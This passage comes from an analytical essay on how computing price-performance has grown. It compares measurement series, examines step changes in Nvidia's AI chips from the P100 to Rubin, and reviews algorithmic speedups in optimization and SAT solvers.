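Estimates disagree partly because they use different tasks. Sandberg and Bostrom found that FLOPS grow as MIPS to the power of 0.89. That would reduce a two-year factor of 2.28 to 2.08, so it explains about half of the gap between their two rates. Even tests of similar tasks can give different growth rates. Nordhaus compared two benchmark suites for personal computers on the same 30 machines over 11 months. One implied 2.1-fold growth in two years and the other 1.6-fold, and the publishers could not tell him why.

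Since processors gained multiple cores that work in parallel, how fast computing gets cheaper has also depended on whether a task can be divided among them. Coyle and Hampton distinguish the time a processor takes to finish one task from the number of tasks it completes in a given time. From 2000 to 2005, performance per dollar on whole-number calculations grew 1.7-fold every two years by the first measure and 3.2-fold by the second. After 2015, floating-point work became more expensive when measured by the time for one task. The CPU figures in the table average four such benchmarks, so they don't show the rate any particular buyer experienced.

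This may also partly explain why Muehlhauser and Rieber's growth rate since 2000 is so much higher than Coyle and Hampton's, although both appear to rely on CPUs. MIPS ratings count instructions, while Coyle and Hampton's benchmarks time real programs. Their sample is also mostly servers. For machines with several chips, they multiplied the price of one chip by the number of chips, which they think probably overstates the cost.

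Prices are as ambiguous as performance. In late 2005, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 Intel processor, and most of the remaining $591 paid for things like disk drives, software and assembly. An index for whole computers must value all these features, whereas Nordhaus counts only the computing. He also criticises the official indexes because they adjust for components such as memory and disk size without measuring performance directly. His index therefore differs from theirs partly because it measures something else, and perhaps also because the official figures contain errors.

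Our World in Data's GPU series uses launch prices, so it misses later discounts and shortages. Epoch AI estimates that the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip before the Blackwell generation, cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. With that price cut and general inflation, the same chip delivered about 25% more performance per inflation-adjusted dollar. Rental prices can change at a different rate. According to AI Impacts, one large Amazon cloud server on a three-year prepaid contract cost $1.17 an hour in April 2015 and $0.62 in October 2017. That is equivalent to the price falling by a factor of 1.7 over two years, slightly faster than for the cheapest GPUs.

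The best available price-performance can also stay nearly flat while the average across purchases rises. In Epoch AI's data, the most cost-effective chip is Google's TPU v6e, which arrived in the third quarter of 2024. From then until the end of 2025, the best price-performance barely changed, but the average more than doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what they cost the two companies to procure, which makes them look cheaper than Nvidia's but has little effect on the growth rate. Between the first and last quarters, the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately improved by a factor of 2.1 per two years, compared with just under 2 for all chips.

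Agreement between series can also mislead when they share data. The 2001 version of Nordhaus's study and Muehlhauser and Rieber's series both imply about 2.4-fold growth every two years since 1940, but both draw heavily on a list of machines compiled by the roboticist Hans Moravec. *The Progress of Computing* notes that Moravec's data had little documentation and some errors, which led Nordhaus to check them against original sources. Sandberg and Bostrom used a different list, by John McCallum, but Nordhaus's 2007 version also relies on McCallum's data for machines up to 2003.

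### How much of the fluctuation comes from measurement

The two tables allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation between periods could come from changes of measure. In the first table, the logarithm of the two-year factor has a variance of 0.15 across the rows that cover 14 years or less since 1945, leaving out the 2001 version and counting AI Impacts once. A change of measure can by itself produce a variance of 0.05, the average over the six same-year comparisons that leave out the official price index. For each comparison, the variance is (ln r)²/2, where r is the ratio between the two measures.

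Differences in measurement would then account for about a third of the apparent fluctuation. Leaving out the comparison of Muehlhauser and Rieber with Coyle and Hampton lowers the share to a fifth, and including the official index raises it to almost three fifths. These comparisons are few and not a random sample, so the estimate shows only that measurement matters a great deal but probably doesn't explain all of the fluctuation.

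The true share may be larger because the series use some of the same data, and errors common to two series do not appear as disagreement. Researchers' expectations can also hide errors. When AI Impacts tried to find clean data on recent prices, its researchers repeatedly got unbelievable results and then searched for the mistake. They point out that the errors left after this process are likely to be those that give believable results.

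Errors also distort growth rates more over short periods. A Wikipedia list of cheap hardware implies that performance per dollar grew 4.3-fold every two years from 1997 to 2015, but AI Impacts could not verify the last entry, which was more than ten times cheaper than any price the researchers found. Correcting that entry by a factor of ten lowers the rate to 3.3-fold. The same correction to the last value of Muehlhauser and Rieber's 74-year series would lower its rate only from 2.4-fold to 2.3-fold. Grace (2017), discussing the AI Impacts investigation, suggests that long-run charts look meaningful for this reason even if each point is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

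Some of the variation within a single series must reflect real changes. The yearly drifts for the six post-war periods in Nordhaus's series have a standard deviation of 0.19. If progress followed a random walk with a constant drift and a volatility of 0.3, ten-year averages would have a standard deviation of only about 0.09, or 0.13 with the strong autocorrelation that Farmer and Lafond assumed. Chance could therefore explain much of the spread between decades, but the acceleration around 1985 is too large to dismiss as noise.

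### Whether progress is faster than exponential

A well-known chart in Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* shows price-performance bending upwards even on a logarithmic scale. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post, adds a 2023 graphics card to this chart and argues that the trend has held since 1900. On the post's fitted curve, the doubling time keeps shrinking and had reached 0.93 years by 2023. By the post's own rough estimates, computing would become about ten times cheaper by 2030 on an exponential trend, but closer to a thousand times cheaper on the fitted curve.

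Progress accelerated overall until about 2000, but two separate jumps, around 1944 and 1985, describe the data better than a continuous acceleration. Nordhaus found almost no progress before 1945, 2.1-fold growth every two years from 1945 to 1980, and 3.6-fold growth every two years after that. Smooth acceleration would make each decade faster than the one before, but in his decade rates only the period after 1985 was faster. Growth slowed slightly at each of the other four post-war boundaries, though none of those changes is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

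After 2006, the evidence no longer supports the curve. A doubling time of 0.93 years equals a two-year factor of 4.4, the rate Nordhaus found for 1985 to 1995. None of the later rows in the table is close to that rate. Epoch AI's average did roughly double each year from mid-2024, but it had grown by only 6% a year from early 2023 until then.

The post answers that a series covering one kind of chip misses the gain from switching to the next. Each technology improves slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off, and the long trend continues because a new one takes over. This is a fair criticism of several rows in the table. Coyle and Hampton also combined CPUs and GPUs in a single index, but they set both to the same value in 2006, so the index leaves out any one-off saving from moving to the cheaper technology. Similarly, Grace noticed that recent hardware was improving slowly but often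 looked much cheaper than older trends predicted, perhaps because growth had been faster at some point in between or because the researchers had converted badly between measures.

However, to sustain the pace of 1985 to 1995, the switch from CPUs to GPUs would have had to make computing some 2,000 times cheaper at once. At Coyle and Hampton's rates, GPU performance per dollar grew about 70-fold from 2006 to 2022, but at the earlier pace it would have grown about 145,000-fold. A 3.6-fold gain from the switch would have been enough to keep up with a doubling every two years.

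A commenter on the post, an AI researcher and former chip designer, used Wikipedia's list to time successive hundredfold gains. The gains took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and 11 years from 2012, which implies two-year improvements of 4.6, 2.8 and 2.3 times. The list is unreliable, as AI Impacts found, but it shows progress slowing rather than accelerating.

Another commenter expected prices to plunge once competition cut into chip makers' profits. In the financial year ending in January 2024, Nvidia had an operating profit of $33 billion on revenue of $61 billion. If it had cut prices enough to eliminate that profit, buyers would have received about 2.2 times as much performance per dollar. That large one-off gain equals only slightly more than two years of progress if performance per dollar doubles every two years.

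### Whether Moore's law has slowed

Transistor counts kept to Moore's law on average up to 2021, but computing power per dollar has grown less steadily. Claims that Moore's law has slowed often combine these two trends. According to Nordhaus, computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law implies from 1982 to 2001. In Coyle and Hampton's data, which begin in the late 1990s, CPU performance grew more slowly than Moore's law in every period.

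The slowdown in CPU price-performance is hard to dispute. The improvement every two years fell from a factor of 2.5 to 1.5 after 2005, and then to almost 1, which means almost no improvement. Coyle and Hampton's summary places the slowdown in the mid-2010s "but not earlier", but their own price figures show a large slowdown in 2005, even when CPUs and GPUs are combined. Their summary fits only the number of tasks a chip completes in a given time, which kept improving at its old rate until about 2015. Chip shortages after 2020 may have made the last period look worse, but the slowdown began before them.

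The evidence for GPUs is weaker. Coyle and Hampton find a statistically significant fall in the two-year factor from 1.9 to 1.5 around 2015. AI Impacts finds a similarly low rate from 2011 to 2017 but no sign of slowing within those years. Grace concludes that price-performance "tentatively looks slower than usual", meaning slower than the tenfold gain every four years that had been normal for two decades.

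How much progress has slowed depends largely on that choice of baseline. A tenfold gain every four years, or a factor of 3.2 every two years, is typical of 1985 to 2006, but that period may have been exceptional. Nordhaus's rates for 1945 to 1985 average a factor of 2.1 every two years. Almost every later series is slower than the 1985 to 2006 rate. Relative to the 1945 to 1985 rate, GPUs have slowed moderately and CPUs severely, while AI chips have not slowed.

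The evidence on AI chips is limited. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 of 2016, which implies a two-year factor of 2.2, the same as in the spending series for 2023 to 2025. But the longer comparison involves only two products, and the spending series covers less than three years. The series' confidence interval, equivalent to two-year factors of 1.9 to 2.8, comes from resampling its quarterly data. If the shocks are permanent and volatility is 0.3, even one standard error either way gives a range of about 1.5 to 3.2. AI chips could be improving no faster than GPUs did from 2015 to 2022, or as fast as computers did in the late 1990s.

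## Why chip performance and prices move in steps

A few years of data on AI chips give only a rough idea of the trend, partly because chips improve in steps. A chip's peak speed is fixed, and its maker usually takes one to three years to replace it with a new model. In the meantime, the chip's price can still rise or fall.

### The arithmetic of a staircase

Suppose a company launches a chip twice as fast as the last one exactly every two years, and nothing changes between launches. Performance then rises in equal steps on a logarithmic scale, so it is almost always above or below the trend line even though progress is perfectly regular. If the line runs through the middle of the steps, each new chip starts a factor of √2 (about 1.4) above it. The line catches up after a year, and just before the next launch the chip is the same factor below it.

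In general, if each chip is F times as fast as the last, the deviation from the trend reaches a factor of √F, so a threefold deviation would require ninefold steps. Delays also increase the deviation. If one launch in the doubling staircase comes a year late, the old chip is at half the trend value by the time its successor arrives.

The measured growth rate depends on how many launches happen to fall within the period.

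| Period measured | Growth over the period | Equivalent two-year factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 or 2 | 1.0 or 4.0 |
| 2 years | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 years | 2 or 4 | 1.6 or 2.5 |
| 5 years | 4 or 8 | 1.7 or 2.3 |
| 9 years | 16 or 32 | 1.9 or 2.2 |

In annual data, growth would alternate between 100% and zero. The yearly changes in the logarithm have a standard deviation of 0.35, which is more than the volatility of 0.3 used earlier for a technology that doubles every two years. But each fast year makes up for a slow one, so the deviations do not accumulate. After ten years, a random walk with a volatility of 0.35 would typically be off its trend by a factor of 3.0, while the staircase never deviates by more than a factor of 1.4.

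### Nvidia's data-center chips from 2016 to 2026

Real launches are less regular. The next table lists Nvidia's main data-center chips since 2016, with their peak performance in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). The 16-bit column uses the same number format for every chip, and the next column uses each chip's fastest floating-point format. B200 is from the Blackwell generation, B300 is from Blackwell Ultra, and Rubin is the newest generation on sale.

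| Chip | Date | 16-bit performance | Fastest format | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | April 2016 | 21.2 | 21.2 (16-bit) | 0.73 |
| V100 | June 2017 | 125 | 125 (16-bit) | 0.90 |
| A100 | May 2020 | 312 | 312 (16-bit) | 1.56 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 989 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 3.35 |
| B200 | March 2024 | 2,250 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 8.0 |
| B300 | August 2025 | 2,250 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 8.0 |
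| Rubin | January 2026 | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 19.2–22 |

The specifications come from Nvidia, and all the dates except Rubin's come from Epoch AI's hardware data. Nvidia presented Rubin at the CES trade show in January 2026 and promised it for the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia now lists it as available.

The following table converts each step into growth over two years. It compares Rubin with the B200 rather than the B300, because the B300 is an intermediate upgrade and its listed date is when it was released, not when it was announced.

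| Step | Years | 16-bit factor | 16-bit, per two years | Fastest-format factor | Fastest format, per two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 1.2 | 5.9 | 19 | 5.9 | 19 |
| V100 to A100 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| A100 to H100 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| H100 to B200 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| B200 to B300 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| B200 to Rubin | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
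| P100 to Rubin | 9.8 | 189 | 2.9 | 1,651 | 4.6 |

At 16 bits, the four main steps after the V100 all fall within or at the edge of the hypothesised range of 1.5 to 3. The step from the P100 to the V100 is far outside it, though its two-year equivalent of 19 is an exaggeration because the two chips launched so close together. The launch dates are also somewhat arbitrary. AIwire (2016) reported that Nvidia's partners expected P100 servers to be available in production only in early 2017, less than half a year before the V100's date in the table.

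A line fitted to the logarithms of 16-bit performance at the six main launches rises by a factor of 2.7 every two years. When the line is lowered to the middle of the steps, the fastest chip on the market is above or below it by a factor of up to 2.4. Both extremes occur on the day the V100 replaces the P100. If the fit starts with the V100 instead, the two-year growth factor falls to 2.3 and the largest deviation to 2.0. It is therefore normal for the leading chip's performance to be this far from the trend, even when the long-run growth rate is fairly steady.

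### New manufacturing processes and larger chips

Part of each step comes from the manufacturing process, which determines how small the transistors on a chip can be. Chip factories introduce a major new process only every few years, and a chip designed for an older process cannot simply switch to it. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator* attributes the P100's gain to both a smaller process, called 16 nm, and a new design.

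Later chips show how progress can fall behind a trend and then catch up. The A100 has 54 billion transistors, made with a 7 nm process (ALCF, 2021). The H100 came 2.4 years later and has 80 billion, made with TSMC's newer 4N process (Tübingen ML Cloud, *H100*). That is 1.5 times as many, whereas Moore's law would predict 2.3 times as many, so the H100 was about a third below the trend that started at the A100. Blackwell came 3.8 years after the A100 and has 208 billion transistors. That is 3.9 times the A100's count, almost exactly the 3.8-fold growth that Moore's law predicts.

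However, Blackwell caught up by using more silicon rather than much smaller transistors. Nvidia made it with 4NP, a process from the same family as the H100's, and joined two large pieces of silicon, called dies, into one GPU. Each die has 104 billion transistors, only 30% more than the H100's single die. In the same 8-bit format, Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but only 1.25 times as fast per die. Its maximum power is 1,200 watts, up from the H100's 700, so its performance per watt is about 1.5 times as high.

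Performance per chip can double simply because the maker sells two dies as one product. Buyers benefit from the combination, for instance through faster communication between the dies, but price-performance does not double, because the second die and the extra electricity cost money.

### Matrix units and smaller number formats

The V100's leap came mostly from a new kind of circuit, the tensor core. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Earlier GPUs processed the elements separately, while tensor cores multiply and add small matrices in a single instruction. Nvidia (2019) rates the V100 at 125 teraflops with tensor cores. Epoch AI lists it at about 31 teraflops at 16 bits without them, only 1.5 times the P100's 21.2. That is a factor of 1.9 per two years, close to an ordinary doubling. Tensor cores multiplied performance by another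 factor of four, and did the same for the A100, which Nvidia rates at 78 teraflops without them and 312 with them.

Smaller number formats also raise performance. A number stored in eight bits is less precise than one stored in 16, but a chip needs less circuitry to multiply it and moves half as much data. The H100 introduced 8-bit floating-point numbers to Nvidia's data-center chips, and Blackwell introduced 4-bit ones. Halving the number of bits doubles the peak speed of the tensor cores in both the H100 and the Blackwell B200. The P100 was 3.1 times as fast as the earlier M40 at 16 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 32 bits, so part of its advantage came from its number format.

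The full 1,651-fold gain from P100 to Rubin breaks down into three factors:

- 8.8 from moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers
- 4 from the introduction of tensor cores
- 47 from everything else, including better processes, more silicon and later improvements to the tensor cores

On a logarithmic scale, smaller number formats account for 29% of the gain, the first tensor cores for 19% and everything else for 52%. Holding the format at 16 bits reduces the gain from 1,651-fold to 189-fold. Also excluding the initial jump from tensor cores reduces it to 47-fold, or 48% a year.

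The broader trend is slower still. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found that 16-bit performance per chip grows by 36% a year, with additional gains from tensor cores and special number formats. Over the 9.8 years from P100 to Rubin, 36% a year would be a 20-fold gain. Rahman's data cover chips from many manufacturers, including small, inexpensive chips, while the table follows only Nvidia's largest. The trend may not completely exclude tensor cores, because the data list the same 16-bit figure for the B200 with and without them. Long-run studies of price-performance find similar rates. In one Epoch AI dataset, 16-bit performance per dollar also doubles every 2.3 years.

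A chip launch can bring a large speedup for one user and almost none for another. According to ALCF, the A100 performs 1.24 times as many ordinary 32-bit operations per second as the V100, and 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations on tensor cores. A user who switches from ordinary 32-bit calculations to TF32, a less precise 19-bit format that the A100 introduced, can get a tenfold gain. Scaled to two years, these gains are factors of 1.2, 1.9 and 4.9.

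Which chip launch stands out also depends on which number formats are counted. The tables count only floating-point formats, but Nvidia lists 1,248 trillion operations per second for the A100 with 4-bit integers. If the tables included that figure, the A100 would be 10 times as fast as the V100 instead of 2.5 times, and the H100 would be 1.6 times as fast as the A100 instead of 6.3 times.

A new chip can be slower than its predecessor for some users, because designers give more of the silicon to the number formats that AI developers want. The B300 is 1.5 times as fast as the B200 with 4-bit numbers and equally fast with 16-bit ones. With the 64-bit numbers common in scientific simulation, an eight-chip B300 system reaches 10 teraflops, while an eight-chip B200 system reaches 296. The B300 figure is 1.25 teraflops per chip, less than a quarter of the 5.3 that Nvidia lists for the P100 from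 2016.

Rubin continues this shift. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, calculates that it is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, but only about 1.6 times as fast with 16-bit ones. (The GB200 is a faster version of the B200, so these factors are slightly smaller than those in the table.)

#### Sparse and dense performance

Nvidia's advertised figures can make a step look larger than it is. Since the A100, its tensor cores have been able to skip zeros in a fixed pattern, which doubles the theoretical speed. Figures that assume such zeros are called sparse, and those that do not are called dense. Nvidia lists 1,979 teraflops for the H100 at 16 bits, but a footnote marks that figure as sparse, so the dense figure is half that, or about 990. Comparing the H100's sparse figure with the A100's dense figure of 312 would give a 6.3-fold increase instead of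 a 3.2-fold one.

Some claims about Rubin also compare sparse figures with dense ones. Tom's Hardware reports 50 petaflops (50,000 teraflops) for Rubin with 4-bit numbers, five times as much as the GB200, but the 50 is a sparse figure and is being compared with the GB200's dense figure of 10. Rubin's dense figure is 35, so the like-for-like gain is 3.5 times. Nvidia's projection that an eight-chip Rubin system will process ten times as much text as a B200 system also uses sparse figures for Rubin and dense ones for the B200.

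#### How quickly developers adopt new formats

Faster numeric formats help only once developers can use them without making their models worse. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) used code and technical reports to identify the formats developers had trained models in. In May 2025, 8-bit training was only just emerging, though the H100 had supported it since 2022. If past patterns hold, 8-bit training could become standard by around 2028, and 4-bit training may follow if developers can keep it stable.

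Gradual adoption therefore spreads one sharp step in peak performance over several years. Actual progress can also continue during a lull in hardware, as developers learn to use formats that their chips already support. Low-precision formats are easier to adopt for running a finished model than for training one. Nvidia reports that models run in its 4-bit format are often within about 1% of their accuracy in an 8-bit format.

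Gains from using fewer bits per number are also harder to repeat than improvements in manufacturing. Going from 16 bits to four took two halvings, and two more would reach a single bit, which can represent only two values. If developers cannot train useful models with fewer than four bits, hardware designers will lose a source of improvement that contributed more than a quarter of the gain since 2016, measured on a logarithmic scale.

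### The slower growth of memory bandwidth

A chip can calculate only as fast as it receives data. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from or write to its memory each second, has generally grown more slowly than peak performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a study of 47 AI chips, found that memory capacity and bandwidth doubled every four years. By contrast, switching from 32-bit calculations to 16-bit ones on tensor cores raised performance about tenfold.

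Bandwidth has grown faster on Nvidia's largest chips. It rose 26-fold or 30-fold from P100 to Rubin, depending on which of Nvidia's two figures for Rubin one uses. That is about a doubling every two years, but far less than the 189-fold growth in 16-bit performance.

The effect on a program depends on how many calculations it makes with each byte of data:

- maximum speed = the smaller of peak performance and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

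At 16 bits, a program had to perform 29 operations per byte to reach the P100's peak speed and 295 to reach the H100's. A program with 100 operations per byte would have been limited by calculation on the P100 but by memory on every later chip in the table. From the V100 to the A100, that program's maximum speed would have grown 1.7-fold, while peak performance grew 2.5-fold. Over two years, those rates correspond to factors of about 1.5 and 1.9.

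Memory bandwidth also rises in steps, but not always at the same time as performance. The B300 has the same bandwidth as the B200, so a 4-bit program limited by memory gains nothing from the 50% increase in peak speed. Rubin increases bandwidth by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 but 16-bit performance by only 1.8, so a 16-bit program limited by memory gains more than one limited by calculation. If one kind of program gains little from one generation, the next can therefore make up part of the difference.

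### Prices set by supply and demand

Steps in performance become steps in price-performance only if prices do not rise by as much. When Nvidia launched the P100, it offered a DGX-1 server with eight of the chips for $129,000, or $16,125 per chip including a share of the rest of the server. Epoch AI's estimate for an H100 in 2023 is $30,000, without a server. The H100 has 47 times the P100's 16-bit performance, but at these prices performance per dollar rose at most 25-fold, before adjusting for inflation. The true gain was probably smaller, since the P100 alone must have cost less than $16,125.

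A chipmaker can charge more for a new chip when buyers want more chips than factories can supply. According to an overview listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand continues to exceed supply. If Nvidia doubled the price of a chip that was twice as fast, price-performance would not change at launch. It might improve later, without any new technology, as supply grew and the price fell.

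Once a chip is on the market, its price-performance changes only when its price does. On a trend where price-performance doubles every two years, a 40% increase in the chip's purchase or rental price cancels about one year of progress.

#### How memory prices fluctuate

Memory is a separate source of price swings. AI chips use stacks of DRAM, and makers have added more with each generation, from 16 gigabytes on the P100 to 80 on the first H100 and 288 on the B300 and Rubin. New memory factories take years to build, so a sudden increase in demand mainly raises prices at first.

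Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and volatility for DRAM imply that costs fall by 36% in a typical year, with a range of 7% to 56% within one standard deviation. If the shocks are independent and normally distributed, DRAM becomes more expensive in about one year out of eight, and ends a two-year period more expensive than it started about one time in 21.

Under this model, memory costs should double within a year less than once every 500 years. Real shortages can be worse than the model implies, because several buyers may compete for limited supply and production may take more than a year to catch up. But even a doubling need not raise the price of an AI chip much. If memory accounts for a fifth of the selling price and the maker passes on only the extra cost, the chip becomes 20% more expensive, equivalent to about half a year of progress on the trend.

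#### Whether price-performance fell

In Epoch AI's purchase data, average price-performance did not fall from one year to the next between 2023 and 2025. It grew slowly until mid-2024 and rapidly afterwards, resembling gradual steps. The data end in 2025, so they don't show whether higher chip or memory prices caused a decline in 2026.

Costs from April 2026 suggest that newer chips still offered much better value than older ones. Nvidia cites a SemiAnalysis benchmark in which generating a million tokens (short pieces of text) with one language model cost about $0.09 on an H100 and $0.02 on a B200. This 4.5-fold advantage is about twice the 2.3-fold gain in 16-bit performance. The two tests used different software and generated text at slightly different speeds, so the hardware may not explain the whole difference in cost. The benchmark also compares the chips at only one date, so it doesn't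 rule out that both had become more expensive since the year before.

Buyers who upgrade would get less performance per dollar only if the price rose by a larger factor than performance. A Rubin chip would have to cost more than 1.8 times as much as a B200 for this to happen to users of 16-bit numbers, and more than 3.9 times as much for users of 4-bit numbers.

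## Progress in solvers, game programs and textbook algorithms

Researchers separate algorithmic progress from hardware progress by running old and new programs on the same computer and comparing the times. The longest records come from fields studied well before modern AI, such as industrial planning, logic problems, board games and factoring large numbers. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, surveyed several of these fields and concluded that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, and that their contribution followed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the 50% to 100% estimate with low confidence and has not updated the findings since. Newer measurements suggest that much of the smoothness comes from averaging over many problems.

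### Optimization solvers

Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, when costs and limits are simple sums. A mixed-integer problem also requires some of the answers to be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses to open. This makes it much harder, and the program, called a solver, has to split it into many cases and rule out as many as possible. Companies pay for fast solvers, so vendors have competed on speed for decades.

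In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared the fastest solver for each problem from around 2001 with the fastest from 2020. The newer software was on average about nine times as fast on linear problems and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer ones. To measure hardware separately, they ran the same old code on a Pentium III and on a recent desktop processor, which was about 20 times as fast. Over 19 years, these gains correspond to a factor every two years of 1.3 for linear software, 1.5 for mixed-integer software and 1.4 for hardware. Mixed-integer software and hardware together gave a thousandfold speedup, or 2.1-fold every two years, almost exactly the doubling trend.

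Koch and colleagues also review earlier studies of CPLEX, a leading commercial solver. The next table converts all these results to two-year factors. Its last column covers only problems that were very large or were hard for the older version to solve.

| Problems | Solvers compared | Years | Speedup | Two-year factor | Hard problems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | CPLEX | 1987–2001 | About 1,000 | 2.7 | – |
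| Linear | CPLEX | 1997–2001 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Linear | Best of each era | 2001–20 | 9 | 1.3 | – |
| Mixed-integer | CPLEX 1.2 and 11.0 | 1991–2007 | 68 | 1.7 | – |
| Mixed-integer | CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 | 1997–2002 | 12 | 2.7 | 12 |
| Mixed-integer | CPLEX 8.0 and 12.5 | 2002–12 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Mixed-integer | Best of each era | 2001–20 | 50 | 1.5 | – |

The averages over all problems run from 1.3 to 2.7, mostly within the hypothesised range of 1.5 to 3. Progress on mixed-integer problems seems to have slowed sharply after 2002, but the study of that period understates the progress because the older version ran out of time on 732 of the 2,928 problems, and the newer one on only 87.

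Single versions differ much more than these averages. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), which includes a chart by Robert Bixby, a co-founder of CPLEX's rival Gurobi, reports an almost tenfold speedup from one CPLEX version that added cutting planes (extra constraints that exclude fractional answers). CPLEX went from version 1.2 to 11.0 in 16 years, so new versions usually appeared within two years of each other, and a tenfold speedup in that time is far above the range. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2021) reports that this version of an academic solver was only 1.17 times as fast as the previous one on mixed-integer problems, and 1.52 times as fast on problems that took more than 1,000 seconds. The two versions came out a little under two years apart. Grace likewise found that some versions of commercial solvers brought more than five times as much progress as others.

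#### How time limits change the result

The table's figure for 1991 to 2007 conflicts with Grace's conclusion that mixed-integer solvers roughly doubled in speed every year. Both appear to come from the same test of CPLEX on 1,852 problems. Doubling every year for 16 years would produce a 65,000-fold speedup, but comparing the first and last versions directly shows only a 68-fold speedup.

The time limit probably explains most of this gap. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the 30,000 seconds allowed. Counting an unfinished problem as taking 30,000 seconds, when it might have taken years, greatly understates the speedup. Comparing each version with the next reduces this error, because neighbouring versions fail on more of the same problems. But multiplying the speedups from many such comparisons compounds any bias in them.

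*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives a doubling every 13 months over 21 years, or 3.6-fold every two years, which is close to Grace's rate. It notes that the head of Gurobi designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains. The same programs can yield a two-year factor of 1.7 or about 4, depending on how researchers combine the results.

Koch and colleagues note that they could have produced any speedup they liked by adding problems the old solvers could not finish and letting those solvers run for longer, so they reported such problems separately. One standard test set had 149 problems that none of the old solvers could finish within 24 hours.

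Speedups also vary widely among problems that both generations of solver can solve. In a selection of nine, the combined speedup from hardware and software ranged from 33-fold to 43,725-fold. The largest gain came on a problem that took the old solver 32 hours and the new one under three seconds. The new solver examined one case, compared with 28,354 for the old one.

Often no solver can handle a mixed-integer problem until a better algorithm suddenly makes it solvable. Improvements in both software and hardware then typically speed up the solution until the problem becomes easy, after which most of the gains come from hardware. Linear problems can also become solvable abruptly. In 2008 researchers published one with 29 million variables that no program could solve. A year later CPLEX solved it in 139 days, and about ten years after that, newer software on a large server took 16.5 hours.

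The fastest available solver can also improve because a new company enters the market. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists several solvers launched since 2019, including COPT from Cardinal Operations and MindOpt from Alibaba, and reports that some of them have ranked among the top performers in standard benchmarks.

### Logic problems

Solving a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem means determining whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. Regular competitions run many solvers on the same computers, which makes SAT one of the best-documented fields.

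Grace analysed the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, which used industrial problems, handcrafted problems and random formulas. She found 189 cases in which an industrial or handcrafted problem appeared in two consecutive competitions and at least one solver finished it. For each case, she divided the best time in the later competition by the best time in the earlier one, then averaged these ratios. The organisers drew new random formulas of the same type for each competition, so for these she compared the 25th and 75th percentiles of the best times between competitions. The next table gives her averages converted to two-year factors.

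| Problems | 2007–09 | 2009–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handcrafted, all | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| First solved in under 1 second | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| First solved in 1 to 100 seconds | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| First solved in over 100 seconds | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Random, 25th percentile | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Random, 75th percentile | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Grace summarises progress as 5% to 15% a year, or 1.1-fold to 1.3-fold in two years. That looks too low, since her figures for industrial and handcrafted problems average 1.5-fold over both periods. Progress was much faster in the second period for every group. The organisers changed computers in 2011, but she thinks the difference is probably too large to be due to the new hardware. Two periods are too few to show whether 2009 or 2011 was the unusual year.

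The ratios for single problems were spread almost evenly between zero and one, with a small share of problems becoming slower. If we ignore the slower ones and treat the spread as perfectly even, one problem in ten sped up more than tenfold and another one in ten by less than 11%. The average ratio would be 0.5, which implies a twofold speedup, while the geometric mean of the speedups would be 2.7. Their ordinary mean would have no fixed value, because a few enormous speedups would dominate it and it would tend to grow as researchers added problems. An analyst could therefore honestly report quite different rates from the same competition, depending on the average used.

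Older records contain even larger jumps. In times collected by the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva, one problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold speedup. Over the next two years, its solution time fell by less than a factor of three. Another problem on the list remained unsolved after 3,000 seconds in every year. Grace warns that Marques-Silva chose the problems to illustrate fast progress and that it is unclear which computers he used.

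#### Old solvers on new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested whether hardware or software had contributed more to progress in SAT solving. They ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three dating from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems.

| Solvers | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
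|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers | 37–73 | 71–93 |
| Three new solvers | 77–106 | 188–195 |

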